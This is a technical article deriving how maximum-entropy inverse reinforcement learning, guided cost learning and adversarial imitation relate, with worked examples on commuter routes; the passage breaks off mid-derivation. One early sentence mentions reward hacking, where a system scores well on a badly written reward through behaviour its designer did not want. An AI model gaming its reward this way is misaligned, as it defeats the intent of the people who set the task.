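# Maximum-entropy reward learning and adversarial imitation: when their gradients coincide

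## What does each of the two methods fit?

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from recorded behaviour, assuming that whoever produced the behaviour was aiming, more or less successfully, at a high reward. Imitation learning is the broader problem of reproducing the behaviour, with or without a reward. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) introduced in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, fits a probability distribution over whole courses of behaviour. Adversarial imitation trains a classifier to tell the expert's behaviour from a learner's copy of it, and trains the learner against the classifier. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016) showed in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* that, with a particular form of classifier, adversarial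 training fits the maximum-entropy model.

### Behaviour, policy and reward

Suppose a commuter drives to work by one of three routes. The motorway is fastest, the main road takes two minutes longer, and the back streets take four minutes longer. At each moment the car is in some state (its position on the road network) and the driver picks an action (a turn). A trajectory τ is the sequence of states and actions from one episode, here one drive; for a language model it would be one complete response. A policy gives each action a probability in each state. A reward function assigns a number to each step, and r(τ) is the sum of those numbers along the trajectory. A demonstration is a trajectory from the expert, here the commuter. The commuter takes the motorway on 50% of days, the main road on 30% and the back streets on 20%, and these proportions make up the demonstration distribution p(τ).

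Ordinary reinforcement learning takes the reward as given and looks for a policy that collects a lot of it, but for many tasks nobody can write the reward down. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of driving, because a good driver balances several aims and the exact trade-off is hard to specify. A badly written reward can also lead to what Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call reward hacking, where a system scores well through behaviour its designer did not want. Showing the task is often easier than describing it. Sometimes the reward is itself what a researcher wants to know. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, mentions labour economists who study how workers choose between job offers, and health economists who want to quantify how physicians weigh risk and benefit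 in treatment decisions.

A reward also transfers more easily than a policy. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a system that learns a reward for each stretch of road from users' trips. The same rewards work for every destination, because a route planner can search for the highest-reward path to any of them. A learned policy would have to store different turns for different destinations. On a road network with about 200 million states, the learned rewards raised route accuracy by 15.9% for driving and 24.1% for two-wheelers.

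### The maximum-entropy model

Behaviour alone does not settle the reward. If every route earned zero, each of the commuter's choices would be optimal, so a reward of zero would explain the record perfectly and predict nothing. At the other extreme, a model in which drivers always take the best route cannot account for someone who uses the back streets one day in five. Ziebart and colleagues dealt with both difficulties by giving every trajectory a probability:

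p_θ(τ) = exp(r_θ(τ)) / Z_θ, where Z_θ = Σ_τ exp(r_θ(τ))

Here r_θ is the reward model, a function with adjustable parameters θ. The partition function Z_θ sums over every trajectory the environment allows, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Trajectories with equal rewards get equal probabilities, and one extra unit of reward multiplies a trajectory's probability by e, about 2.7. The best route is therefore the most probable, but worse routes remain possible. If every route has zero reward, each now has a probability of one third, which contradicts the commuter's record. The formula holds for deterministic dynamics, where an action in a given state leads to exactly one next state, but needs modification for random dynamics.

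The exponential form comes from the principle of maximum entropy. Entropy, −Σ P(τ) log P(τ), measures how spread out a distribution P is. Ziebart and colleagues look for the most spread-out distribution that still reproduces the demonstrations' average features f(τ), such as miles of motorway or number of left turns, so that the model commits itself to nothing beyond those averages. The method of Lagrange multipliers gives, for every trajectory,

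−log P(τ) − 1 + θ·f(τ) + μ = 0

where θ enforces the match in features and μ makes the probabilities add up to one. Hence P(τ) is proportional to exp(θ·f(τ)), and the multipliers θ are the weights of a reward that is linear in the features. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this justification lapses when a neural network replaces the linear reward. One can still maximise the likelihood of the demonstrations under the same formula, and in their judgement that works well in practice.

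The maximum-entropy model normalises over whole trajectories rather than over the choices at each junction, and this affects the probability it gives each path. In an example from Ziebart and colleagues, three equally good paths lead from A to B, and two of them share their opening stretch. The maximum-entropy model gives each path a third. A rival model, which sets the probability of each turn from the best reward still reachable after it, gives the separate path 50% and the other two 25% each, only because those two start along the same road.

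The 2016 paper on adversarial networks and *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) both write the model as exp(−c_θ(τ)) / Z, with a cost c_θ instead of a reward. Setting r_θ = −c_θ gives the formula above. The loss in both papers is the negative log-likelihood, so its gradient with respect to θ has the opposite sign from the gradients below.

### The likelihood gradient

Fitting the model means choosing θ to make the demonstrations as probable as possible. The average log-likelihood is

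L(θ) = E_p[log p_θ(τ)] = E_p[r_θ(τ)] − log Z_θ

where E_p stands for the average over trajectories from p. Only log Z_θ takes any work to differentiate:

∇ log Z_θ = (1 / Z_θ) Σ_τ exp(r_θ(τ)) ∇r_θ(τ) = Σ_τ p_θ(τ) ∇r_θ(τ)

The right-hand side is an average over the model's own distribution, so

∇L(θ) = E_p[∇r_θ(τ)] − E_{p_θ}[∇r_θ(τ)]

A step along this gradient pushes rewards up on the demonstrations and down on the trajectories that the current model makes probable. The two effects cancel when the averages are equal.

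Suppose the commuter's reward has one parameter, r_θ(τ) = −θ × (minutes of delay), so ∇r_θ is minus the delay. The demonstrations have an average delay of 1.4 minutes. At θ = 0, the model gives the three routes equal probability and its average delay is 2 minutes, so the gradient is −1.4 + 2 = 0.6 and θ increases. At θ = 0.35, the model's average delay is 1.14 minutes, so the gradient is −0.26 and θ decreases. The likelihood peaks near θ = 0.23, where the model gives the routes probabilities of 49.5%, 31.0% and 19.5%. These are close but not equal to the commuter's 50%, 30% and 20%, because one parameter can match only one average.

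The average over p is easy to compute from the recorded drives. The average over p_θ is hard to compute because it runs over every possible trajectory and changes whenever θ does. Three exits at each of twenty junctions already give about 3.5 billion trajectories. Ziebart and colleagues avoided listing them by using dynamic programming. A backward pass from the destination computes a partition function for every road segment, which gives the probability of each turn. A forward pass then uses these probabilities to compute the expected number of visits to each segment. They applied the model to GPS records of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, on a network of more than 300,000 road segments, and saved time by restricting the possible paths to a fixed class of reasonably good ones. The model's most likely route matched at least 90% of the distance driven on 53% of test trips, compared with 43%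 for the predicted fastest route.

Dynamic programming needs a known environment and a manageable number of states. A robot arm handling unfamiliar objects has neither, and a language model has far too many possible responses to enumerate. With deterministic dynamics, p_θ is also the distribution of trajectories from the soft-optimal policy, which maximises expected reward plus entropy, so finding that policy is another way to obtain p_θ. But this is a complete reinforcement learning problem, and *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) notes that every gradient step on the reward requires solving a new one.

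### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates a sum over one distribution with samples from another. Let q(τ) be a distribution that is easy to sample from and whose probabilities are easy to compute. A policy in a deterministic environment with a fixed starting state qualifies: the probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of its actions. Call this policy, seen as a distribution over trajectories, the sampler. Multiplying and dividing by q(τ) gives

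Z_θ = Σ_τ q(τ) · exp(r_θ(τ)) / q(τ) = E_q[exp(r_θ(τ)) / q(τ)]

provided q(τ) is above zero for every possible trajectory. So one draws M trajectories from q, gives each the weight w_j = exp(r_θ(τ_j)) / q(τ_j), and takes the average weight as the estimate of Z_θ. The same weights estimate the awkward half of the gradient:

E_{p_θ}[∇r_θ(τ)] ≈ Σ_j w_j ∇r_θ(τ_j) / Σ_j w_j

A trajectory gets a large weight if the sampler produces it less often than the model would, and a small weight if the sampler produces it more often.

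The estimate of Z_θ is right on average, but it can be very noisy. With θ = 0.35 again (more exactly, half the logarithm of 2), exp(r_θ) is 1 for the motorway, 1/2 for the main road and 1/4 for the back streets, so Z_θ = 1.75. If the sampler chooses these routes with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, ten drives with one on the motorway, three on the main road and six through the back streets give an estimate of 1.3, while a split of three, three and four gives 2.2. If the sampler instead takes the motorway only 1% of the time and splits the rest almost evenly between the other two routes, fifty drives will more often than not miss the motorway, giving an estimate near 0.76. A single motorway drive among the fifty has a weight of 100 and raises the estimate to about 2.7.

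The ideal sampler is p_θ itself, because every weight then equals Z_θ and one sample is enough. Nobody can sample from p_θ directly in a hard problem, but a policy can move towards it. In guided cost learning, Finn and colleagues alternate between updating the reward with weighted samples and improving the policy on the current reward by reinforcement learning, so that the policy produces more of the trajectories that contribute most to Z_θ. They report that with small batches they also had to add demonstrations to the policy's samples, because otherwise the objective can become unbounded, and often did.

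### The classification game

Adversarial training comes from generative modelling. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) train a generator, which produces artificial samples such as images, together with a discriminator, which estimates the probability that a sample is real. In imitation learning, the policy is the generator and the demonstrations are the real samples. The best-known example of this arrangement is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL).

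Write D(τ) for the discriminator's probability that τ is a demonstration, when demonstrations and policy samples turn up equally often. Training minimises the logistic loss

ℓ(D) = −E_p[log D(τ)] − E_q[log(1 − D(τ))]

This loss is small when D is near 1 on demonstrations and near 0 on policy samples, and it punishes confident errors: D = 0.01 on a demonstration costs 4.6, against 0.69 for D = 0.5. Goodfellow and colleagues worked out the best possible discriminator for a fixed generator. If D can be any function, its value at each trajectory is a separate choice, and the contribution of τ to the loss is −p(τ) log D(τ) − q(τ) log(1 − D(τ)). The derivative with respect to D(τ) is zero when p(τ) / D(τ) = q(τ) / (1 − D(τ)), which gives

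D*(τ) = p(τ) / (p(τ) + q(τ))

The output of a perfectly trained discriminator determines the ratio of a trajectory's density under the demonstrations to its density under the policy. If the output is 0.75, that trajectory appears three times as often in demonstrations as in policy samples.

For the commuter, with θ = 0.35 and the sampler that favours the back streets, the quantities come out as follows.

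| Route | Demonstrations p | Model p_θ | Sampler q | Weight exp(r_θ) / q | Best discriminator D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.20 | 5.00 | 0.71 |
| Main road | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 1.67 | 0.50 |
| Back streets | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.29 |

Next, training shifts the policy towards trajectories that the discriminator rates as likely demonstrations, here from the back streets to the motorway. This changes q, so the discriminator needs retraining, and the two updates alternate. Goodfellow and colleagues take only one or a few discriminator steps for each generator step, because training the discriminator to its optimum each time would take too much computation and would overfit a finite dataset. They prove that if the discriminator reached its optimum every time, and both models were flexible enough, small updates would bring the generator's distribution to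 that of the data. At that point D* is 1/2 everywhere and the loss is log 4, about 1.39, the same as for blind guessing.

The discriminator never needs Z_θ, because it outputs a probability for one trajectory at a time. But its optimum moves whenever the policy does, which seems wrong for a description of the commuter's preferences, since those don't depend on how well somebody else has learned to copy the commuter's driving. Maximum-entropy learning maximises a likelihood over all possible trajectories, while adversarial imitation trains a classifier against a policy that keeps changing. Yet once importance sampling supplies the average that maximum-entropy learning is missing, both methods raise a score on the demonstrations and lower it on the policy's samples. It remains to explain why a likelihood and a classification loss would lead to the same adjustment, and under what conditions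 they do.

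## How does a likelihood become a classification loss?

The optimal discriminator, D*(τ) = p(τ) / (p(τ) + q(τ)), depends on the data density p and the generator's density q. In an ordinary adversarial network, we can't compute either one. An image generator, for example, turns random numbers into pictures, and there is usually no practical way to calculate the probability of a given picture. When the generator is a policy, q is easy to compute, so only p is unknown. In their paper on adversarial networks, Finn and colleagues put the known value of q into the formula and have the classifier estimate only p.

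### The reward inside the classifier

For the estimate of p they use the maximum-entropy model, with a free parameter Ẑ in place of the partition function:

φ(τ) = exp(r_θ(τ)) / Ẑ

This fitted density adds up to one only if Ẑ equals Z_θ, and nothing in the set-up forces that. Substituting φ for p gives the discriminator

D(τ) = φ(τ) / (φ(τ) + q(τ))

Since 1 − D(τ) = q(τ) / (φ(τ) + q(τ)), the denominators cancel in the logit:

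log D(τ) − log(1 − D(τ)) = log φ(τ) − log q(τ) = r_θ(τ) − log Ẑ − log q(τ)

A standard binary classifier computes a score, adds a constant bias, and passes the result through the sigmoid function 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) to get a probability. Here the score is the reward and the bias is −log Ẑ. Unlike a standard classifier, this one also subtracts log q(τ), a known number for each trajectory, before applying the sigmoid. Gradient descent learns the normaliser as one more parameter, so it no longer has to be computed as a sum over billions of trajectories.

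D equals D* when φ = p, which means r_θ(τ) = log p(τ) + log Ẑ. This condition does not involve the sampler. Against the sampler that takes the motorway 20% of the time, the best logit for the commuter's motorway drives is log(0.5 / 0.2) = 0.92. If the policy improves and takes the motorway 40% of the time, the best logit falls to log(0.5 / 0.4) = 0.22. Adding log q back gives log 0.5 = −0.69 in both cases. The optimal discriminator therefore changes with the policy, but the log q term accounts for all of the change, so the reward can stay the same. Finn and colleagues suggest that this may make training much more stable, though their paper contains no experiments to test it.

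### Noise-contrastive estimation

Fitting a density by classification predates adversarial networks. A model is unnormalised when we can compute its density only up to the constant that makes it integrate to one. Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2010), in *Noise-contrastive estimation*, proposed fitting such models by logistic regression. Their method draws noise samples from a fixed distribution of known density and trains a classifier to separate them from the data. The classifier's logit contains the model's log-density, and the normalising constant is learned along with the model's other parameters.

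Maximum likelihood cannot treat the normaliser Ẑ as a free parameter, because the average of log φ over the demonstrations would grow without limit as Ẑ shrank towards zero. In the classification loss, a smaller Ẑ raises D on the demonstrations but also raises it on the noise, where a high D is an error. For the commuter with θ = 0.35 and the sampler that favours the back streets, lowering Ẑ from 1.6 to 0.1 raises the average log φ from −0.96 to 1.82, which is impossible for a probability distribution over three routes. The same change worsens the classification loss from 1.26 to 2.61.

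Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2012), in *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics*, proved that with unlimited data and an unrestricted φ, the loss has a single optimum at φ = p, provided the noise covers the data. At this optimum φ adds up to one, even though they don't constrain it to. With a parametric model, the guarantee also requires that some value of θ reproduce p exactly. Under mild technical conditions, the estimates of θ and the normaliser then converge to the true values as the samples grow. *Contrastive Bayesian Inference for Unnormalized Models* (2026) gives the normaliser a prior distribution and infers it jointly with θ from the classification likelihood.

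The choice of noise matters a good deal when noise samples are scarce, and less as their number grows. If the noise looks nothing like the data, the classifier can separate them by some crude feature and learn little else. Gutmann and Hyvärinen therefore recommend noise that resembles the data, and as many noise samples as compute allows. For a model that is already normalised, noise with exactly the data's distribution gives estimates with twice the variance of maximum likelihood when there is one noise sample per data point, and 1.1 times the variance when there are ten. Working with two later variants of the method, Olmin, Lindqvist and colleagues argue in *On the connection between Noise-Contrastive Estimation and Contrastive Divergence* (2024) that the noise should instead resemble the current model. The two recommendations converge as the model approaches the data, but they can differ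 widely early in training.

Goodfellow (2014), in *On Distinguishability Criteria for Estimating Generative Models*, compared noise-contrastive estimation with adversarial networks and found that both have the same central objective. In noise-contrastive estimation, the learned model is inside the classifier and the negative examples come from a fixed source. In an adversarial network, the learned model is the generator, and the classifier contains no explicit density. Finn and colleagues use two learned models, a reward model inside the classifier and a policy that supplies the negative examples and keeps improving.

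### Guided cost learning

Fixed noise works poorly for long trajectories. Random torques on a robot arm will almost never slide a plate into a dish rack, so random trajectories reveal little about which careful movements are better than others. Guided cost learning draws its samples from an improving policy instead. It has no classifier, and its objective is the importance-sampled likelihood:

(average of r_θ over the demonstrations) − log[(1/M) Σ_j exp(r_θ(τ_j)) / q(τ_j)]

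This formula shows why small batches made the objective unbounded. Suppose the reward model can score each route separately and a batch of policy samples contains no motorway drives. Raising the motorway's reward then increases the first term and leaves the second unchanged, so the objective has no maximum. Once the demonstrations are added to the samples, the second term includes exp(r_θ) for the motorway. When the motorway's reward is large, each extra unit of it lowers the objective by nearly one unit through the second term and raises it by only half a unit through the first, since half the demonstrations use the motorway.

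With mixing, the samples come from μ = (p + q)/2, so the weights should divide by the density of μ, which can't be computed exactly because p is unknown. Finn and colleagues fitted a Gaussian distribution to the demonstrated trajectories and used its density in place of p. They also kept samples from earlier policies, dividing by the average density of all the policies that had contributed.

To check the weights, they generated 40 demonstrations from known distributions for a simulated point mass and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the learned behaviour and the true one. This divergence is zero when two distributions are identical. Summed over 100 time steps, it was 231 with the true demonstration density in the weights and 273 with the Gaussian approximation. Without weights, the method recovered roughly the right average trajectory but greatly overestimated the spread around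 it. The system is very simple, and a Gaussian may describe more varied demonstrations badly.

Training the sampler improved results on a real robot. Given 25 to 30 human demonstrations per task, the robot using guided cost learning placed a dish in the correct slot of a rack in every trial and poured 84.7% of the almonds from one cup into another. With an earlier method that draws all its samples from one distribution, it never placed the dish correctly and poured only 10% of the almonds.

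### The fitted normaliser as an importance-sampling estimate

To connect this method to the classifier, Finn and colleagues replace the Gaussian stand-in for p with the fitted density φ. The mixture's density then becomes μ̃ = (φ + q)/2. With this choice they prove three facts:

1. For a given θ, the Ẑ that minimises the discriminator's loss is an importance-sampling estimate of Z_θ.
2. At that Ẑ, the discriminator's loss and the importance-sampled likelihood loss have the same derivative with respect to θ, if one holds the importance weights fixed.
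3. The policy's loss is its expected cost minus its entropy, plus a constant.

The proof of the first fact needs only the logistic loss and one derivative. Because φ + q = 2μ̃, the discriminator's two outputs are D = φ / (2μ̃) and 1 − D = q / (2μ̃). The loss is therefore

ℓ = −E_p[log φ] + E_p[log 2μ̃] − E_q[log q] + E_q[log 2μ̃]

Now log φ = r_θ − log Ẑ, and an average over p plus an average over q is twice the average over μ. This gives

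ℓ = log Ẑ − E_p[r_θ] − E_q[log q] + 2 E_μ[log μ̃] + 2 log 2

Only log Ẑ and the average over μ depend on Ẑ. The derivative of φ with respect to Ẑ is −exp(r_θ) / Ẑ², and the derivative of μ̃ is half of that. Hence

∂ℓ/∂Ẑ = 1/Ẑ − (1/Ẑ²) E_μ[exp(r_θ) / μ̃]

Setting this to zero and multiplying by Ẑ² leaves

Ẑ = E_μ[exp(r_θ(τ)) / μ̃(τ)]

which completes the proof. The solution is a minimum, and the only one, because the loss is a strictly convex function of the bias −log Ẑ.

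The formula has the same form as the earlier estimate Z_θ = E_q[exp(r_θ) / q], except that the samples come from μ instead of q and μ̃ is used as an estimate of their density. If φ equals p, then μ̃ equals μ and the estimate is exact. Otherwise it can be wrong. For the commuter at θ = 0.35, Ẑ ≈ 1.61, while Z_θ is 1.75.

Ẑ appears on both sides of the equation, since μ̃ contains it. But exp(r_θ) / μ̃ equals 2ẐD, so the condition reduces to E_μ[D] = 1/2. The bias is right when the discriminator's average output, over equal numbers of demonstrations and policy samples, is one half. The same property holds for any logistic regression with a free intercept, where the average predicted probability matches the proportion of positive examples.

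By the same identity, no trajectory can have a weight above 2Ẑ, because D cannot exceed 1. For the earlier sampler that takes the motorway only 1% of the time, a motorway drive has a weight of about 2.9 in the mixture instead of 100. *A Family of Computationally Efficient and Simple Estimators for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2012) similarly notes that the ratio multiplying noise-contrastive gradients always stays below one.

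Other fields had derived this estimator in different ways. Martino (2026), in *A unifying view of contrastive learning, importance sampling, and bridge sampling*, shows that for a fixed θ, noise-contrastive estimation of the normaliser is an optimal form of bridge sampling, which combines samples from a model with samples from a second distribution. The estimator also matches Bennett's acceptance-ratio method, which physicists use to compute differences in free energy. The match assumes that one of the two sets of samples comes from the model. Demonstrations come from the model only when p = p_θ, which is not the case for most of training.

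### What the construction requires

The classifier needs the value of q(τ) for every trajectory it classifies, including the demonstrations, so the generator must have a density that can be evaluated. A language model meets this requirement because it computes the probability of each successive token (a word or part of a word), and the product of these is the probability of the whole response. Mixtures of policies also meet it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) describes a single-step classifier trained against an equal mixture of policies, with the mixture's action probability in the denominator.

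The sampler must also give positive probability to every trajectory that the expert might produce. Where q(τ) = 0, D(τ) = 1 whatever the reward is, so the loss gives no information about that reward. Gutmann and Hyvärinen give the example of data on the positive half of the number line and noise on the negative half, which makes it impossible to recover the data's density. Many policies give every action positive probability and so formally satisfy the condition. But if q(τ) is 10⁻¹², D(τ) is close to 1 across a very wide range of rewards, and the policy will almost certainly never produce that trajectory as a negative example.

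The bias must also be free to vary. In the commuter's one-parameter model, the motorway's reward is zero for every θ. Fixing Ẑ at 1 would make φ equal to 1 for the motorway, so D would be 1 / (1 + 0.2) = 0.83. The correct value is 0.71, which no choice of θ could produce. A reward network with its own adjustable constant can absorb log Ẑ, so it doesn't need a separate bias parameter.

Ranking noise-contrastive estimation, a variant of noise-contrastive estimation, trains a classifier to identify one real data point among J noise samples. The classifier assigns candidate j the probability w_j / Σ_k w_k, where w_j = exp(r_θ(τ_j)) / q(τ_j). Any constant in the reward cancels, so there is no bias to fit. Olmin and colleagues prove that this is maximum likelihood with an importance-sampling estimate that includes the data point among its samples. Guided cost learning similarly mixes demonstrations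 into its samples, but assigns their weights differently.

### The logit without log q

Many adversarial methods train an unrestricted classifier and never subtract log q. The classifier's best logit is then log p(τ) − log q(τ), which compares the expert with the current policy. Suppose the policy has improved on the original sampler and now takes the motorway on 40% of drives, the main road on 40% and the back streets on 20%.

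| Route | Best logit, original sampler | Best logit, improved sampler | Logit plus log q, either sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 0.92 | 0.22 | −0.69 |
| Main road | 0.00 | −0.29 | −1.20 |
| Back streets | −0.92 | 0.00 | −1.61 |

Judging by the record, the commuter prefers the main road to the back streets. The logit against the improved sampler is negative for the main road only because this policy uses it too often, 40% of the time compared with the commuter's 30%. The logit is useful for correcting the policy, but anyone who took it for the commuter's reward would wrongly conclude that the commuter prefers the back streets.

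The problem remains under other loss functions. Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka (2016), in *f-GAN*, extended adversarial training to a large family of measures of the difference between two distributions, and the best classifier output always depends only on the ratio p/q. When the policy matches the expert, that ratio is 1 everywhere, so the output is constant. Dai, Almahairi and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating Energy-Based Generative Adversarial Networks*, explain why the discriminator's output must become constant in an ordinary adversarial network. If the discriminator still scored some samples above others, the generator would shift towards them and away from the data, so the match could not last. The discriminator that contains q also outputs 1/2 everywhere when the policy matches the expert, but the reward inside it is still log p + log Ẑ.

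Generative adversarial imitation learning uses an unrestricted classifier, and Finn and colleagues note that its users keep the policy and discard the classifier after training. Some recent work uses the classifier's output as a reward. Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, train a classifier on eight features of a language model's responses and take log D as the reward, without the policy's density. They refit the classifier as the policy changes, because one fitted only to the initial policy can keep rewarding features that no longer separate the model's responses from the demonstrations. *Learning To Sample From Diffusion Models Via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the logit to estimate the density ratio between expert and policy, and leaving out log q is correct for that purpose.

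## When do the two reward gradients coincide?

A discriminator with log q in its logit contains a reward model, which is trained by following the gradient of a classification loss. Maximum likelihood would train the same reward model by following the likelihood gradient. Finn and colleagues call the two procedures equivalent, and later papers repeat the claim, but it rests on three separate results. For any sampler, the discriminator gradient equals the gradient of an importance-sampled approximation to the likelihood. If the sampler has the same distribution as the model, the discriminator gradient is exactly half the likelihood gradient. If the model already fits the demonstrations, both gradients are zero. Outside these last two cases, the two gradients generally differ, and one can raise a reward that the other lowers.

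### Both gradients as sums over trajectories

As a single sum, the likelihood gradient reads

∇L(θ) = Σ_τ (p(τ) − p_θ(τ)) ∇r_θ(τ)

The discriminator maximises E_p[log D] + E_q[log(1 − D)], which is −ℓ, the negative of the logistic loss. The reward enters only through the logit, r_θ − log Ẑ − log q. Since q and Ẑ stay fixed while θ changes, the gradient of the logit is just ∇r_θ. The derivative of log D with respect to the logit is 1 − D, and that of log(1 − D) is −D. The discriminator gradient is therefore

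−∇ℓ = Σ_τ [p(τ)(1 − D(τ)) − q(τ)D(τ)] ∇r_θ(τ)

From the definition of D, qD = φ(1 − D), so

−∇ℓ = Σ_τ (p(τ) − φ(τ)) (1 − D(τ)) ∇r_θ(τ)

Mnih and Teh (2012), in *A fast and simple algorithm for training neural probabilistic language models*, write the noise-contrastive gradient in this form. It differs from the likelihood gradient in two ways. First, the fitted density φ replaces p_θ, which makes no difference if Ẑ = Z_θ. Second, each trajectory is weighted by 1 − D, the classifier's probability that it came from the policy. A trajectory that the policy almost never produces has a weight near zero, so it barely affects the reward even when φ is very inaccurate for it.

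In a small example, three trajectories, A, B and C, make up 60%, 30% and 10% of the demonstrations. Each has its own reward parameter, so the gradient has three components. All rewards start at zero, so Z_θ = 3, the model gives each trajectory a probability of one third, and the likelihood gradient is (0.267, −0.033, −0.233).

If the sampler produces C 80% of the time and each of the other two 10% of the time, the best Ẑ again makes D average one half over the mixture μ = (p + q)/2. Here D = 1 / (1 + Ẑq), and Ẑ = 4 satisfies this because 0.35 × 0.714 + 0.20 × 0.714 + 0.45 × 0.238 = 0.5.

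| Trajectory | p | p_θ | q | φ | 1 − D | Likelihood gradient | Discriminator gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.333 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.286 | 0.267 | 0.100 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.333 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.286 | −0.033 | 0.014 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.333 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.762 | −0.233 | −0.114 |

The two gradients disagree about B. It makes up 30% of the demonstrations, less than the 33% the model predicts, so maximum likelihood lowers its reward. The discriminator gradient raises B's reward because 30% is more than the fitted density of 25%. The weights 1 − D are always positive, so they can't cause this reversal by themselves when every trajectory has its own parameter. With Ẑ set to the true value of 3, the discriminator gradient would be (0.062, −0.008, −0.165). All three signs would then match those of maximum likelihood, but C's reward would change much more than A's, whereas maximum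 likelihood changes A's slightly more.

The full discriminator gradient in the table is only about 13 degrees from the likelihood gradient, so a small enough step along it still makes the demonstrations more probable. But if B's reward were the model's only parameter, such a step would make them less probable.

### The surrogate identity

The discriminator gradient is still the exact gradient of something, whatever the sampler. Finn and colleagues prove that this something is the objective of guided cost learning, with the current model in the importance weights. With μ̃ = (φ + q)/2 as before, define

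S(θ) = E_p[r_θ(τ)] − log E_μ[exp(r_θ(τ)) / μ̃(τ)]

The second term estimates log Z_θ. To build this surrogate, one computes μ̃ at the current parameters and then treats it as a constant. Differentiating gives

∇S = E_p[∇r_θ] − E_μ[exp(r_θ)∇r_θ / μ̃] / E_μ[exp(r_θ) / μ̃]

When Ẑ minimises the classification loss, the denominator on the right is Ẑ itself, as the previous section derived. Dividing exp(r_θ) by Ẑ gives φ, so

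∇S = E_p[∇r_θ] − E_μ[(φ / μ̃)∇r_θ]

Now φ/μ̃ = 2D, and twice an average over μ is an average over p plus an average over q. Hence

∇S = E_p[∇r_θ] − E_p[D∇r_θ] − E_q[D∇r_θ] = E_p[(1 − D)∇r_θ] − E_q[D∇r_θ]

which is the discriminator gradient. The proof never assumes that the sampler is close to the model, or that the model is close to the demonstrations. It does need Ẑ at its optimum, and a training run that updates the bias by gradient steps alongside θ will only approximate that.

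Treating μ̃ as a constant is an extra condition, which Finn and colleagues point out in their proof. They justify it on the grounds that μ̃ does not appear in the quantity of interest, log Σ exp(r_θ), but only in the weights used to estimate that sum from samples. *Guided Cost Learning* did not need this condition because the densities in its weights did not depend on the current reward parameters. When the weights include the current model, θ appears in both the numerator and the denominator.

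Differentiating μ̃ as well as exp(r_θ), with Ẑ held fixed, would ruin the method because raising every reward could increase the objective without limit. The ratio exp(r_θ)/μ̃ never exceeds 2Ẑ, so the estimate of Z_θ would be bounded, but the average reward of the demonstrations would not. In the three-trajectory example with a uniform sampler, differentiating through the weights gives (0.367, 0.142, −0.008). These entries sum to 0.5 rather than the zero obtained with frozen weights, so part of the step raises the rewards overall.

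The frozen weights also limit the identity to the current surrogate. Every update of the reward, the policy or Ẑ changes μ̃ and so produces a new surrogate. The discriminator's objective and S have the same gradient at the current θ, but they are different functions, and their values need not rise and fall together.

### Is the partition-function estimate unbiased?

How good an approximation S is depends on its estimate of Z_θ. An estimate is unbiased if it is right on average over random samples. Finn and colleagues say that knowing the generator's density gives them an unbiased estimate of the partition function, with no assumptions about the generator. Their formula contains p̃, some estimate of the demonstrations' density, and the average value of the formula is

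E_μ[exp(r_θ) / (½p̃ + ½q)] = Σ_τ exp(r_θ(τ)) · (p(τ) + q(τ)) / (p̃(τ) + q(τ))

The true Z_θ includes exp(r_θ) exactly once for each trajectory. If p̃ = p, the fraction on the right is 1 for every trajectory, so the claim is correct. But p is unknown, and the connection to adversarial networks requires p̃ = φ.

In the example, exp(r_θ) is 1 for each trajectory. With φ in the weights, the fractions are 2.00 for A, 1.14 for B and 0.86 for C, so the estimate is 4 instead of 3. More samples would not help, because 4 is the average over infinitely many. Correcting Ẑ inside φ, so that p̃ is the correctly normalised p_θ, only lowers the estimate to 3.33. The error arises because A is more frequent in the demonstrations than under the model, and a weight based on the model doesn't correct for the excess.

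This error also explains the reversed sign. The surrogate's second average should run over the model distribution, (0.333, 0.333, 0.333), but it effectively runs over φμ/μ̃, which is (0.500, 0.286, 0.214) and closer to the demonstrations. B's share of 0.286 is below its 30% of the demonstrations, so its reward goes up instead of down.

The estimate is right for any rewards in two cases. In the first, φ = p, and the model has already learned the demonstrations. In the second, q = p_θ, so every weight equals Z_θ and the demonstrations have no influence on the estimate. Finn and colleagues contrast their estimator with an earlier one by Kim and Bengio, which does not use the generator's density and is accurate only when the generator samples correctly from the model. With φ in the weights, the new estimator also needs the generator to sample correctly until the model fits the data.

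They also conclude that training is consistent even if the generator can never match the data. This still holds if the reward model is flexible enough to fit the demonstrations, but it follows from the noise-contrastive guarantee that the best φ is p, not from an unbiased estimate during training.

The biased estimate may still be the better choice. In the example, the plain estimate E_q[exp(r_θ)/q] is unbiased, but its weights are 10, 10 and 1.25, and an estimate from a single sample has a standard deviation of 3.5 around the true value of 3. The biased estimate, which uses the mixture, has a single-sample standard deviation of 1.9 around 4. By root-mean-square error, it is more accurate with up to eight samples, after which the plain estimate is more accurate. For long trajectories, where the plain weights can vary by many orders of magnitude, the bias could be worth accepting even with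 far larger samples.

### A sampler equal to the model

Suppose the policy has caught up with the reward, so that q = p_θ. Setting Ẑ = Z_θ then makes φ equal to q, so D is 1/2 everywhere and its average is one half, as the optimal Ẑ requires. The discriminator gradient becomes

−∇ℓ = ½ Σ_τ (p(τ) − p_θ(τ)) ∇r_θ(τ)

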